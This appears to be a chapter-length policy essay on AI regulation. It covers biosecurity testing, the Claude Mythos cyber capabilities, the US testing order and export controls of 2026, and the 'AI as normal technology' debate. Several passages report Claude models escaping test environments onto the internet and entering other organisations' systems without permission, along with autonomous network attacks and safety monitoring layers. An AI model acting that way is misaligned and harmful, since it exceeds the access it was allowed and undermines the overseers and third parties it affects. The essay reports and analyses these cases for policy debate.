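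In June 2026 Anthropic placed its Mythos 5 model above the first threshold and below the second, but called its decision on the second "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. Anthropic also sets the second threshold, and its *Risk Report* (2026) records a recent revision.

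In a review of the September judgment, MCNAIR urged Anthropic to work with outsiders on new tests for the second threshold, run more tests with human participants, and commission independent assessments of the risk. This advice is sensible because the judgment is close and the company making it also sells the model.

SecureBio tested OpenAI's latest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, before its release on 17 November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the model scored about 61 per cent on a test of practical virology questions, against 21.6 per cent for human experts. The score excludes questions that the model refused to answer, so it measures what the model knows, not what an ordinary customer can get from it. GPT-6.2 Astra did about three points better than GPT-6 Astra on this test and worse on two others, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change. The model may still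 add a great deal compared with what was available on the internet in 2023.

Developers have started to test for judgment as well as knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test based on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet made public. The model reads about an experiment and estimates how likely the result is to support a given hypothesis. In another test, the model works with harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. Such tests come closer to measuring the skill covered by Anthropic's second threshold, but a simulated laboratory cannot show how well a beginner would do in a real one.

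### Guarding the materials

One reading is that information was never the main obstacle, so governments should guard against the steps that come after it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a biological attack also requires materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. They want governments to track access to dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps in the defences. These measures are part of a wider argument for resilience, and would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

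They also want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA for laboratories can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. A law requiring every supplier to do this would be technology-neutral, since it would apply equally whether the customer got the idea from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. In the invented example, better control of materials might cut the chance of obtaining them from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The chance of a successful attack would then fall from 8 in 10,000 back to 2 in 10,000, the level before AI was added.

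But the United States has not done this thoroughly. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points to gaps in DNA screening and in the federal rules on risky research. Screening for known dangers also works less well against new ones, and it does little against a government. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to that analysis, cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker but mostly cannot block a state programme, which other countries have to deter.

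Researchers disagree about how much protection a lack of practical skill gives. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes basic manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in days with supervision or weeks without it, from diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. People often lump these skills together. About 7,500 students, including some still at school, compete each year to engineer biological systems. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a barrier, but argue that someone could do serious harm without it.

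The laboratory trial supports both sides to some extent. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, which is more than the researchers had expected for a task that supposedly depends on personal instruction. Yet only about one in 15 of that group completed the whole core sequence. Beginners can evidently learn basic skills, but combining several of them is much harder. That difficulty may not last, because AI's advice has improved on problems such as choosing materials and working out what went wrong.

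### Safeguards on the model

The other reading starts from the size of the possible harm. If a successful attack killed a million people, the extra 6 chances in 10,000 in the invented example would mean 600 more expected deaths per attempt. On these numbers, a developer should be willing to spend a lot to remove the increase, even though any single attempt would almost certainly fail.

The weakness of this argument is that a large enough imagined catastrophe can justify almost any precaution. It needs some evidence about how well the precaution works and what burden it imposes. That burden falls largely on biologists, because filters do not reliably distinguish vaccine researchers from attackers. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that its Claude Fable 5 model blocked by about 85 per cent, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*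 (2026). Anthropic wanted to reduce false alarms, but continued to block work with obvious dual uses, such as virology and toxicology. The company offers biomedical research organisations a version with fewer restrictions after checking who they are, as described in its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Safeguards should also be judged by their marginal effect. A filter reduces risk only to the extent that the person it stops cannot get the same help elsewhere, from a rival's model or from an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting information with dangerous uses from 2025 models, despite the safeguards. A developer-based rule that covered every leading company would reduce risk more than one company's caution, but it would not reach copies of a model that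 people have already downloaded.

Safeguards may matter more for trained people than for the novices in the trials. According to Gounder, Anthropic described five cases in September 2026 in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. The company stopped them voluntarily. Scientists already have laboratories and practical skills, so the obstacles that most of the novices couldn't overcome would hardly slow them down. The expert teams in RAND's exercise were more like these scientists, but they used models that are now almost three years out of date.

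Some faults can also be found only by testing the model. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, and its products have separate filters that check requests and answers. When SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the filters turned off, the model refused only 2 per cent of one set of dangerous requests, although earlier models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every one. The filters had blocked these requests throughout, so the public was never exposed to the fault, but filters can fail, and OpenAI can turn them off for customers it trusts. A company that screens DNA orders could not have discovered the fault, and SecureBio found it only because OpenAI gave it access three weeks before release.

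## Claude Mythos Preview and the American testing order of June 2026

SecureBio found that fault because OpenAI chose to give it early access. In June 2026, the United States government also asked for early access, in its case to models that are exceptionally good at breaking into computers. The administration had promised not to hinder the AI industry, and its request came two months after an announcement by Anthropic.

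### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A *vulnerability* is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to crash a machine, steal data or take control, and an *exploit* is a working method of doing so. Few people could find and exploit the harder vulnerabilities, and Anthropic wrote that its model was now better at this than all but the most skilled of them.

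One bug had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years, and it let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several vulnerabilities to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine. Maintainers had fixed both problems before the announcement. For many others that had not yet been fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that will let anyone check later that the company had the details in April.

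The model did nearly all of this without human guidance. Anthropic attributed the ability to general skill at coding and reasoning, so a company that only wants to improve a model's programming may also make it better at hacking. A rule on hacking tools would not have covered Mythos Preview, because Anthropic did not build it as one.

Anthropic gave the model to defenders first. Its Project Glasswing began with eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use to look for vulnerabilities in their own systems and in open-source programs. It also gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

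The project combined *nonproliferation*, which reduces harm by limiting who can obtain a dangerous capability, with *resilience*, which makes society better able to block, withstand and recover from attacks. Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same ability soon, so restricting access could only provide time for repairs. It is doubtful that this was enough time, because Anthropic itself wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

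All of this came from the company that made the model. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran separate tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes continued improvement on individual puzzles that involve breaking into a deliberately flawed system, and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. It calls the model a step up in a field where performance was already improving rapidly.

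The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports that the model solved 73 per cent of the expert-level puzzles. It was also the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it took over in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders or security monitoring, so the result shows what the model could do to a poorly defended company, but not how it would fare against a well-defended one such as a bank.

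Three successes in ten suggests high reliability at each step. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get each one right about 96 per cent of the time to finish that often (0.963³² ≈ 0.3). At 99 per cent a step, it would finish about 72 per cent of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore make a model that succeeds occasionally succeed most of the time, and something like this followed. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer Mythos completed all of AISI's simulations. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded even the faster rate, though AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

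### From a scrapped draft to a signed order

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and in December 2025 he signed an order against state AI laws. But by May 2026 his Commerce Department had announced a task force from several agencies to test AI models, and leading American companies had agreed to submit models to it before release. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the tests would cover risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and that the White House was considering an order requiring approval before any model could be released.

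The draft that reached Trump's desk was milder, proposing a voluntary review with up to 90 days of early access for the government. Trump dropped it on 21 May. AI companies and David Sacks, his former AI czar, had warned that 90 days was too long for such a fast-moving industry, according to University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. But executives at several of the largest companies also told officials that their models kept getting more powerful and that the White House couldn't put off an order forever. Officials worked through a weekend, met on Monday and had a text ready for Trump to sign on Tuesday 2 June. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, describes weeks of argument inside the White House between people who wanted agencies to act before the disruption came and people who wanted light regulation.

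Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the second text nearly identical to the draft that Politico had published on 22 May. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, finds two notable differences. The signed version adds the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult, and it cuts the review from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the result the industry's latest victory against heavier oversight. That is true of the review's length, but the companies did not get rid of the review itself, and some of them evidently didn't want to.

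### What the order asks for

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), relies on existing law to deal with criminals. It directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases under the statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud when someone uses AI to break into a computer. This approach is consistent with Easterbrook's argument. Another part of the order strengthens defences against attackers, whatever tools they use. It orders agencies to protect federal systems, sets up a clearing house to coordinate finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and aims to get defensive tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

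Only Section 3 treats AI models as a special case. Several agencies must develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities and set a threshold on it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If it will, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. This arrangement is roughly the same as Project Glasswing, with the government added as the first partner.

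The 30 days of government access are counted back from the date selected partners get the model, not from its public release. If a company plans to give a covered model to selected banks on 1 March 2027 and to everyone on 1 April, the government's access could begin on 30 January, two months before the public release. The order does not limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

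A capability threshold measures something much closer to the harm than a compute threshold does. It would cover a small model that hacks well but not a huge one that hacks badly. But a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, while nobody can test its skill until the model exists. The order's benchmark also covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold.

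Section 3 ends by ruling out any reading that would authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This reflected a legal limit as well as a policy choice. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute, and that courts would have quickly stopped an attempt. The order cites no such statute, and developers can ignore the process without breaking any law.

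### The first test of "voluntary"

Ten days later the government took a model off the market by a different method, export controls. The Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Fable 5 was the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic offered to the public. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal institute, describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but Americans also lost access.

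Next, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch until the government asked it not to. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of Trump, concludes that these steps together amount to licensing. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, says that events by late June had confirmed its author's argument, made when Trump signed the order, that it was really setting up compulsory approval. Twelve days is a short wait compared with drug approval, but a company that has just watched a competitor lose its product would find it hard to refuse a request.

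The Center for American Progress also concedes that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have imposed them. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February over a contract and an attempt to label the company a supply chain risk, so either a security concern or a grudge could have produced the ban. Without published criteria, outsiders have little way to judge which it was.

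The episode also shows that general law can be harsher than a rule written for AI, contrary to a common assumption in the debate over special rules. The AI order imposed no binding requirements, while export controls, which are decades old and cover machine tools and chemicals as well as software, shut down a product overnight.

### Since August

Officials completed the voluntary framework by the order's deadline of 1 August and briefed companies on it three days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day. Semafor expected the framework to resemble tests already under way. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework.

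The public knows about the contents only from people who attended the briefings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art". The framework excludes open models. This makes some sense while open models trail closed ones, because the government should already have seen a given ability in a closed model by the time an open one reaches it. But unlike the closed model Anthropic withdrew in June, an open model cannot be withdrawn once it is released, so the framework excludes the releases for which testing beforehand would matter most.

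The benchmark and the threshold are classified. There is a reasonable case for this, since attackers could learn from a published test which abilities worry the NSA, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. That case doesn't apply to the procedure, which the order never classified. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes an official as saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

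In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a coalition of more than 25 organisations from the left and right that asked Trump to publish the framework. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026) objects to the government getting priority access to models through a confidential process. The White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) explains the coalition's fear that secrecy will entrench the largest companies while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. Dickinson warns that big companies shape the rules meant to restrain them, and this concern is even stronger when only those companies have read the rules.

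A day after the letter, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* confirmed that the framework's text was still secret. It was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, such as which models the framework covers and whether a company that joins may share its model with a foreign government. The last question matters in practice because of the British tests of Mythos. So little has been published that nobody outside the process can say how often the reviews have found a problem or delayed a model since August.

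The administration did publish its next step. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
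2. A separate internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An outside auditor checks it again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives all the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The first layer includes ensuring that models do not break into systems by themselves. By then, Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. These incidents happened during testing, so a government review that starts a month before the first partners receive a model could easily come too late to prevent them. The accord therefore addresses a risk that the June order mostly misses.

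The accord has no legal force, though its text leaves room for later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it only "a start", whereas Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility.

Access to the models has meanwhile widened. The April policy of letting only a few dozen defenders use such a model lasted about two months, until the first Fable appeared. On 6 October Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals and moved the Glasswing members into one of them. In November it released Fable 5.2 to the general public with strong cybersecurity safeguards and kept the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for approved organisations.

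### Was the capability new?

The special process looks like an overreaction if Mythos Preview only did what older tools already did, but faster. The best evidence that it did more came on 28 July, when Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method of signing digital documents that was a candidate for an American standard. HAWK was meant to be safe even from quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic said the model worked for 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

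Anthropic says the attack effectively halves the strength of a key. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each additional bit doubles the attacker's work. A key meant to take 2^128 steps to break would then take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer.

HAWK was still a candidate that nobody had deployed, so no one's data was at risk, and the purpose of the review is to find such weaknesses. People find them too. In 2022 two mathematicians, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke SIKE, another candidate that had survived years of scrutiny, with an attack that ran in about an hour on a single processor core. The model's 60 hours also can't be compared directly with the two years of review, because reviewers didn't work on HAWK for that whole time. But the attack on HAWK exploited a weakness in the signature scheme itself, which a tool that tests software for mistakes does not look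 for.

Automated bug-finding tools are the main evidence on the other side. In the essay that recommends guarding dangerous biological materials, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that these tools surpassed people at finding bugs long ago, and that their makers shared them freely. A fuzzer, a typical example, feeds a program far more odd inputs than a human tester could try, until something makes it crash. Attackers could download these tools as easily as anyone else, and governments did not require a review before release. This precedent is a good reason not to assume that superhuman skill at finding bugs leads to disaster, and it forms part of a wider argument against restricting models.

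The precedent only partly fits Mythos Preview. One of the vulnerabilities it found had been in FFmpeg, a program that handles video, for 16 years. Automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. A fuzzer also stops at the crash. An attacker who used one still needed experts to work out whether the crash was dangerous, write an exploit, get into the network and move through it from machine to machine. Mythos Preview did all of those jobs on AISI's undefended network.

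Attackers who already have a team gain less from a model like Mythos. In late October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Futurism reported in November that, according to Binance's investigation, the attackers had prepared for months, using sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argued that the hijacking of this tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, keeping such a model from the thieves would probably have changed little. A technology-neutral duty on exchanges to secure their systems, including their AI tools, would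 have addressed the problem more directly.

One theft by a government's hackers can't establish how much AI helps other attackers. As in biology, AI probably adds the most risk by helping people who have the motive but lack the skill, and in computer security they don't need a laboratory or dangerous materials to act on the advice. Some tool or expert already had each of the model's abilities before 2026. Combining them in one product that people can rent is a much larger change than any single ability, because it increases the number of possible attackers.

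The law against breaking into computers needs no amendment to cover this. But a review before release might give hospitals and banks a few weeks to repair their systems before a new ability becomes common, which a criminal statute cannot do.

### A special process without a definition of AI

The order covers models based on their measured ability to do one dangerous thing, and it doesn't define AI. This is close to what Schuett recommended when he advised legislators to start from the risk and avoid the term "AI". The administration never said that AI was different in kind, and its order doesn't need that claim. A government that thinks special rules for AI are a mistake can accept such a test more easily than a general AI law, because most AI will never come near the threshold.

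The order was still a large step. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes it as this administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order lays the groundwork for a compulsory system, since any such system would need a government benchmark for judging when a model has become dangerous. Congress would still have to grant the legal power to make the system compulsory.

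A threshold can also restrain the government by limiting its interventions to dangerous models. This restraint was missing in the summer of 2026. Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules, and the classified benchmark does little to change this. The agencies only have to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so if officials ask a company to wait, it may have no way to show that its model scored below the threshold.

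## The argument that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, make what is probably the best current case against exceptional controls on AI. They set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, and defended it in May 2026 in another essay for the institute, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. The export controls that took Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 were the kind of measure they had argued against a month earlier.

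Brooks argued that AI was too weak to need its own controls, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to transform society over several decades, as electricity did. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), their latest statement of this view, calls advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology". They use "normal" to mean only that governments should treat AI as they have treated other technologies of that kind. A new record on a mathematics test does little to weaken their argument, because they already expect models to keep improving.

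### From a better model to a changed workplace

Researchers improve what a model can do, companies turn that ability into products, and people and organisations adopt the products by changing how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these three steps happen at very different speeds. A model can improve in months, but developing products and adopting them usually take much longer.

A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, shows how far a capability can be from a useful product. Epic, which makes hospital software, found the tool accurate in its own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis.

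Adoption can be slower still. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had little visible effect on productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they trained and organised workers. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI is following the same pattern. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. In a guide to the essay on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they also play down how quickly ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users, writing that these were curious early users and that the next 100 million apparently took about a year.

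If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most benefits and harms arise when people put AI to use, which gives legislators time and many points at which to intervene. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 critique from the AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, replies that they looked at the most cautious adopters. A hospital may take years to buy a sepsis tool, but a doctor can open ChatGPT between patients. The critique cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey in which about 12 per cent had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, one percentage point more than the year before. The two surveys evidently asked about different things, and both are now old. Even the lower figure matters to a regulator, because a rule on what hospitals buy does not cover a doctor's own chatbot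 subscription.

The AI Futures Project also points out that AI companies are among the most important adopters of AI. They face few of the barriers that slow hospitals and can use each model to build the next. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a model cannot remove external obstacles, such as slow institutions, by improving its own design. But they admit in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one.

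In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR's estimate that AI accounts for most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic makes "nowhere close" hard to defend, though it doesn't establish that the cycle has begun. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues were listing the prospects of recursive self-improvement among the subjects the world needs evidence on.

### Intelligence and power

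Narayanan and Kapoor think that people who worry about superintelligence should focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, instead of intelligence. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. On this view, a model that outscores every human on a test has little power of its own until somebody gives it a bank account, a password or a machine to run.

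People can keep control of a very capable system by limiting what it can reach, and engineers already know ways to do this. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires. A circuit breaker automatically stops a system that leaves its safe range. Stock markets adopted such breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, which automated trading is thought to have contributed to.

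The AI Futures Project finds the distinction unhelpful. It compares intelligence with size, which is also hard to define. People could argue about whether a very long, thin snake is larger than a man, but a jumbo jet is larger by any sensible measure, and a capable enough machine would be more intelligent in the same way. This is a fair defence of the word "intelligence", but it doesn't address the practical point that a system needs access to do harm.

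A more serious problem for Narayanan and Kapoor is that people do not always grant that access carefully. They expect people to trust a system with important tasks only after it has performed well on minor ones. The AI Futures Project's counterexample is Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. After an untested update in 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it factual questions. The Claude models that got onto the internet during tests had access that nobody had meant to give them. Limits on access are a good idea, but companies in a hurry do not reliably set them.

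### When the user is an attacker

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that slow adoption offers little protection against criminals, who don't have to reorganise a company before they can use a new tool. For misuse, they ask whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and what society can do to shift that balance.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the model is a good place to stop an attack. Suppose a thief wants to trick a company's employees by e-mail. The thief's software searches social media for employees who reveal personal details, asks a model to write each of them a friendly message, and logs in with any passwords they give away. The model receives only a request for a persuasive e-mail, which could equally come from a marketing department, so it can't refuse the thief without also refusing legitimate marketers. Mail filters, browser warnings and staff training work against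 the message whether a person or a model wrote it.

Phishing is an especially good example for the normal-technology argument because the dangerous request looks just like an honest one. A request to make a particular virus spread more easily is rarer and easier to recognise, although filters for such requests have also blocked many honest biologists.

Narayanan and Kapoor's historical example is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Worms did billions of dollars of damage, and for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and getting better at distributing fixes. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this was painful and that government help with security could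 plausibly have reduced the harm. They expect AI to upset the balance again, with schools, hospitals and power grids among the most exposed. But the losses from worms were mostly money and time, which people could recover, so the example supports patience only for harms of roughly that kind.

Their 2025 essay explicitly leaves out military AI, so it offers no view on Brooks's drones.

### Three marks of an extraordinary measure

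Thompson had written that AI might compel the government to adopt "extraordinary" regulations, without defining the word. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor offer three marks by which to judge how extraordinary a measure is:

1. It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of a harm that somebody anticipates and nobody has yet demonstrated.
2. It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
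3. It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

Each of these marks raises the standard of justification for a measure, but none rules it out. The standard also rises if a milder alternative would deal with the same risk. The table applies the marks to a duty to publish a safety plan and to a requirement that developers get a licence before release.

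| Mark | Duty to publish a safety plan | Licence to release a model |
|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | Slightly: it applies before any harm, but the company may still release what it likes | Strongly: nobody outside may use the model until an agency approves it |
| Burdens people who did not cause the harm | Slightly: the company must write a plan and publish it | Strongly: it delays the company and all its honest customers |
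| Bypasses normal lawmaking | No, if a legislature passes it | No, if a legislature passes it; yes, if the executive imposes it alone |

A licensing law passed by Congress would therefore have two of the marks. The export controls of June 2026 arguably had all three, although the Commerce Department imposed them under existing powers. Narayanan and Kapoor rated voluntary pre-release testing, which was still a rumour when they wrote, fairly low on the scale.

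The marks also describe much ordinary regulation. The American register of people who keep dangerous pathogens consists almost entirely of honest scientists. Screening synthetic DNA orders, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, burdens suppliers and customers before anyone has done harm. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that screening stops very little legitimate work, whereas a licence can stop a whole product. That is a good answer, but it depends on how burdensome and effective a measure is, which the marks do not measure.

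The 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay sets such a high standard of justification because it holds that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It argues that estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe are beliefs of this kind because they have no solid basis. An insurer can count past car accidents and a poker player can calculate the odds, but AI risk has no comparable record and no precise model. The essay's argument would therefore rule out any calculation that multiplies a guessed probability by a million deaths.

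Their objection to such numbers is sound, but a legislature has to decide without them. If it does nothing, it assumes that the risk is small enough to leave alone, and the people exposed to the risk could reasonably reject that assumption too.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. They call a catastrophe of this kind a *speculative risk*, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the matter. The AI Futures Project objects to giving such risks a lower priority. The asteroid example tends to support that objection, because astronomers took the 2 per cent chance seriously enough to keep measuring. They also had seven years to find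 the answer, and waiting for research is safe only if it produces an answer before the harm occurs.

### Uranium, encryption and bomb recipes

Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as a milder alternative to nonproliferation, which they think is hard to enforce and makes society fragile. Nonproliferation, as they use the term, includes licences to build or distribute powerful models, bans on open-weight models, and export controls on the hardware and software that other countries would need.

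Narayanan and Kapoor's main comparison is with nuclear weapons. Limiting the spread of those weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Those limits have been at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is very hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck because the main techniques are widely known and rivals can match the best models within months. The closest equivalent is the advanced chip, but they regard American export controls on chips as a modest measure that cannot keep dangerous abilities from spreading. Running a copy of an open-weight model takes far fewer chips than training it did.

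A government serious about nonproliferation would therefore have to go further and restrict open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Narayanan and Kapoor ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop. They add that the nuclear rules did not need rebuilding every few years, whereas AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. Asking supporters to set a limit in advance is reasonable, and a law can do this, for instance by naming the abilities it covers and setting an expiry date.

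They also fear that a country that relies on keeping models scarce could be left with few other defences if one model leaked or someone found a cheaper way to train one. Scarcity also means that many products depend on the same few models and share their flaws, just as the machines that worms spread through in the 2000s shared the flaws of Microsoft Windows. And only the few companies allowed to build such models could study their safety closely.

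They are wary of restrictions because of two American episodes from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime with their instructions. The federal government also tried to limit encryption, which scrambles messages so that outsiders can't read them. It controlled exports of encryption software, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action later undid these restrictions, and online banking and shopping now depend on encryption.

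The encryption episode is a strong warning about the harm regulation can do, because officials nearly held back something that now protects almost everyone. But encryption mainly helps defenders, while a model that finds software flaws helps whoever uses it first. The bomb bill is a less exact precedent, because a model can answer questions and correct a user's mistakes, which a page of instructions can't do. Still, the final version of the bill showed that legislators can narrow a sweeping rule until it applies only to the guilty. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a case that went the other way, in which terrorist dynamite attacks helped bring about an expansion of government surveillance that Americans came to accept.

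### What a few months are worth

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, calls the 2025 essay one of the best and wisest things he has read about AI. He agrees that the economy has so far behaved as the essay predicts, with average growth and with American unemployment still under 5 per cent in May 2026. But he has doubts about risk, because AI models acquire abilities that even their developers do not foresee. Cars changed the world, he observes, but they did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He thinks this difference could justify stopping companies from selling some AI models.

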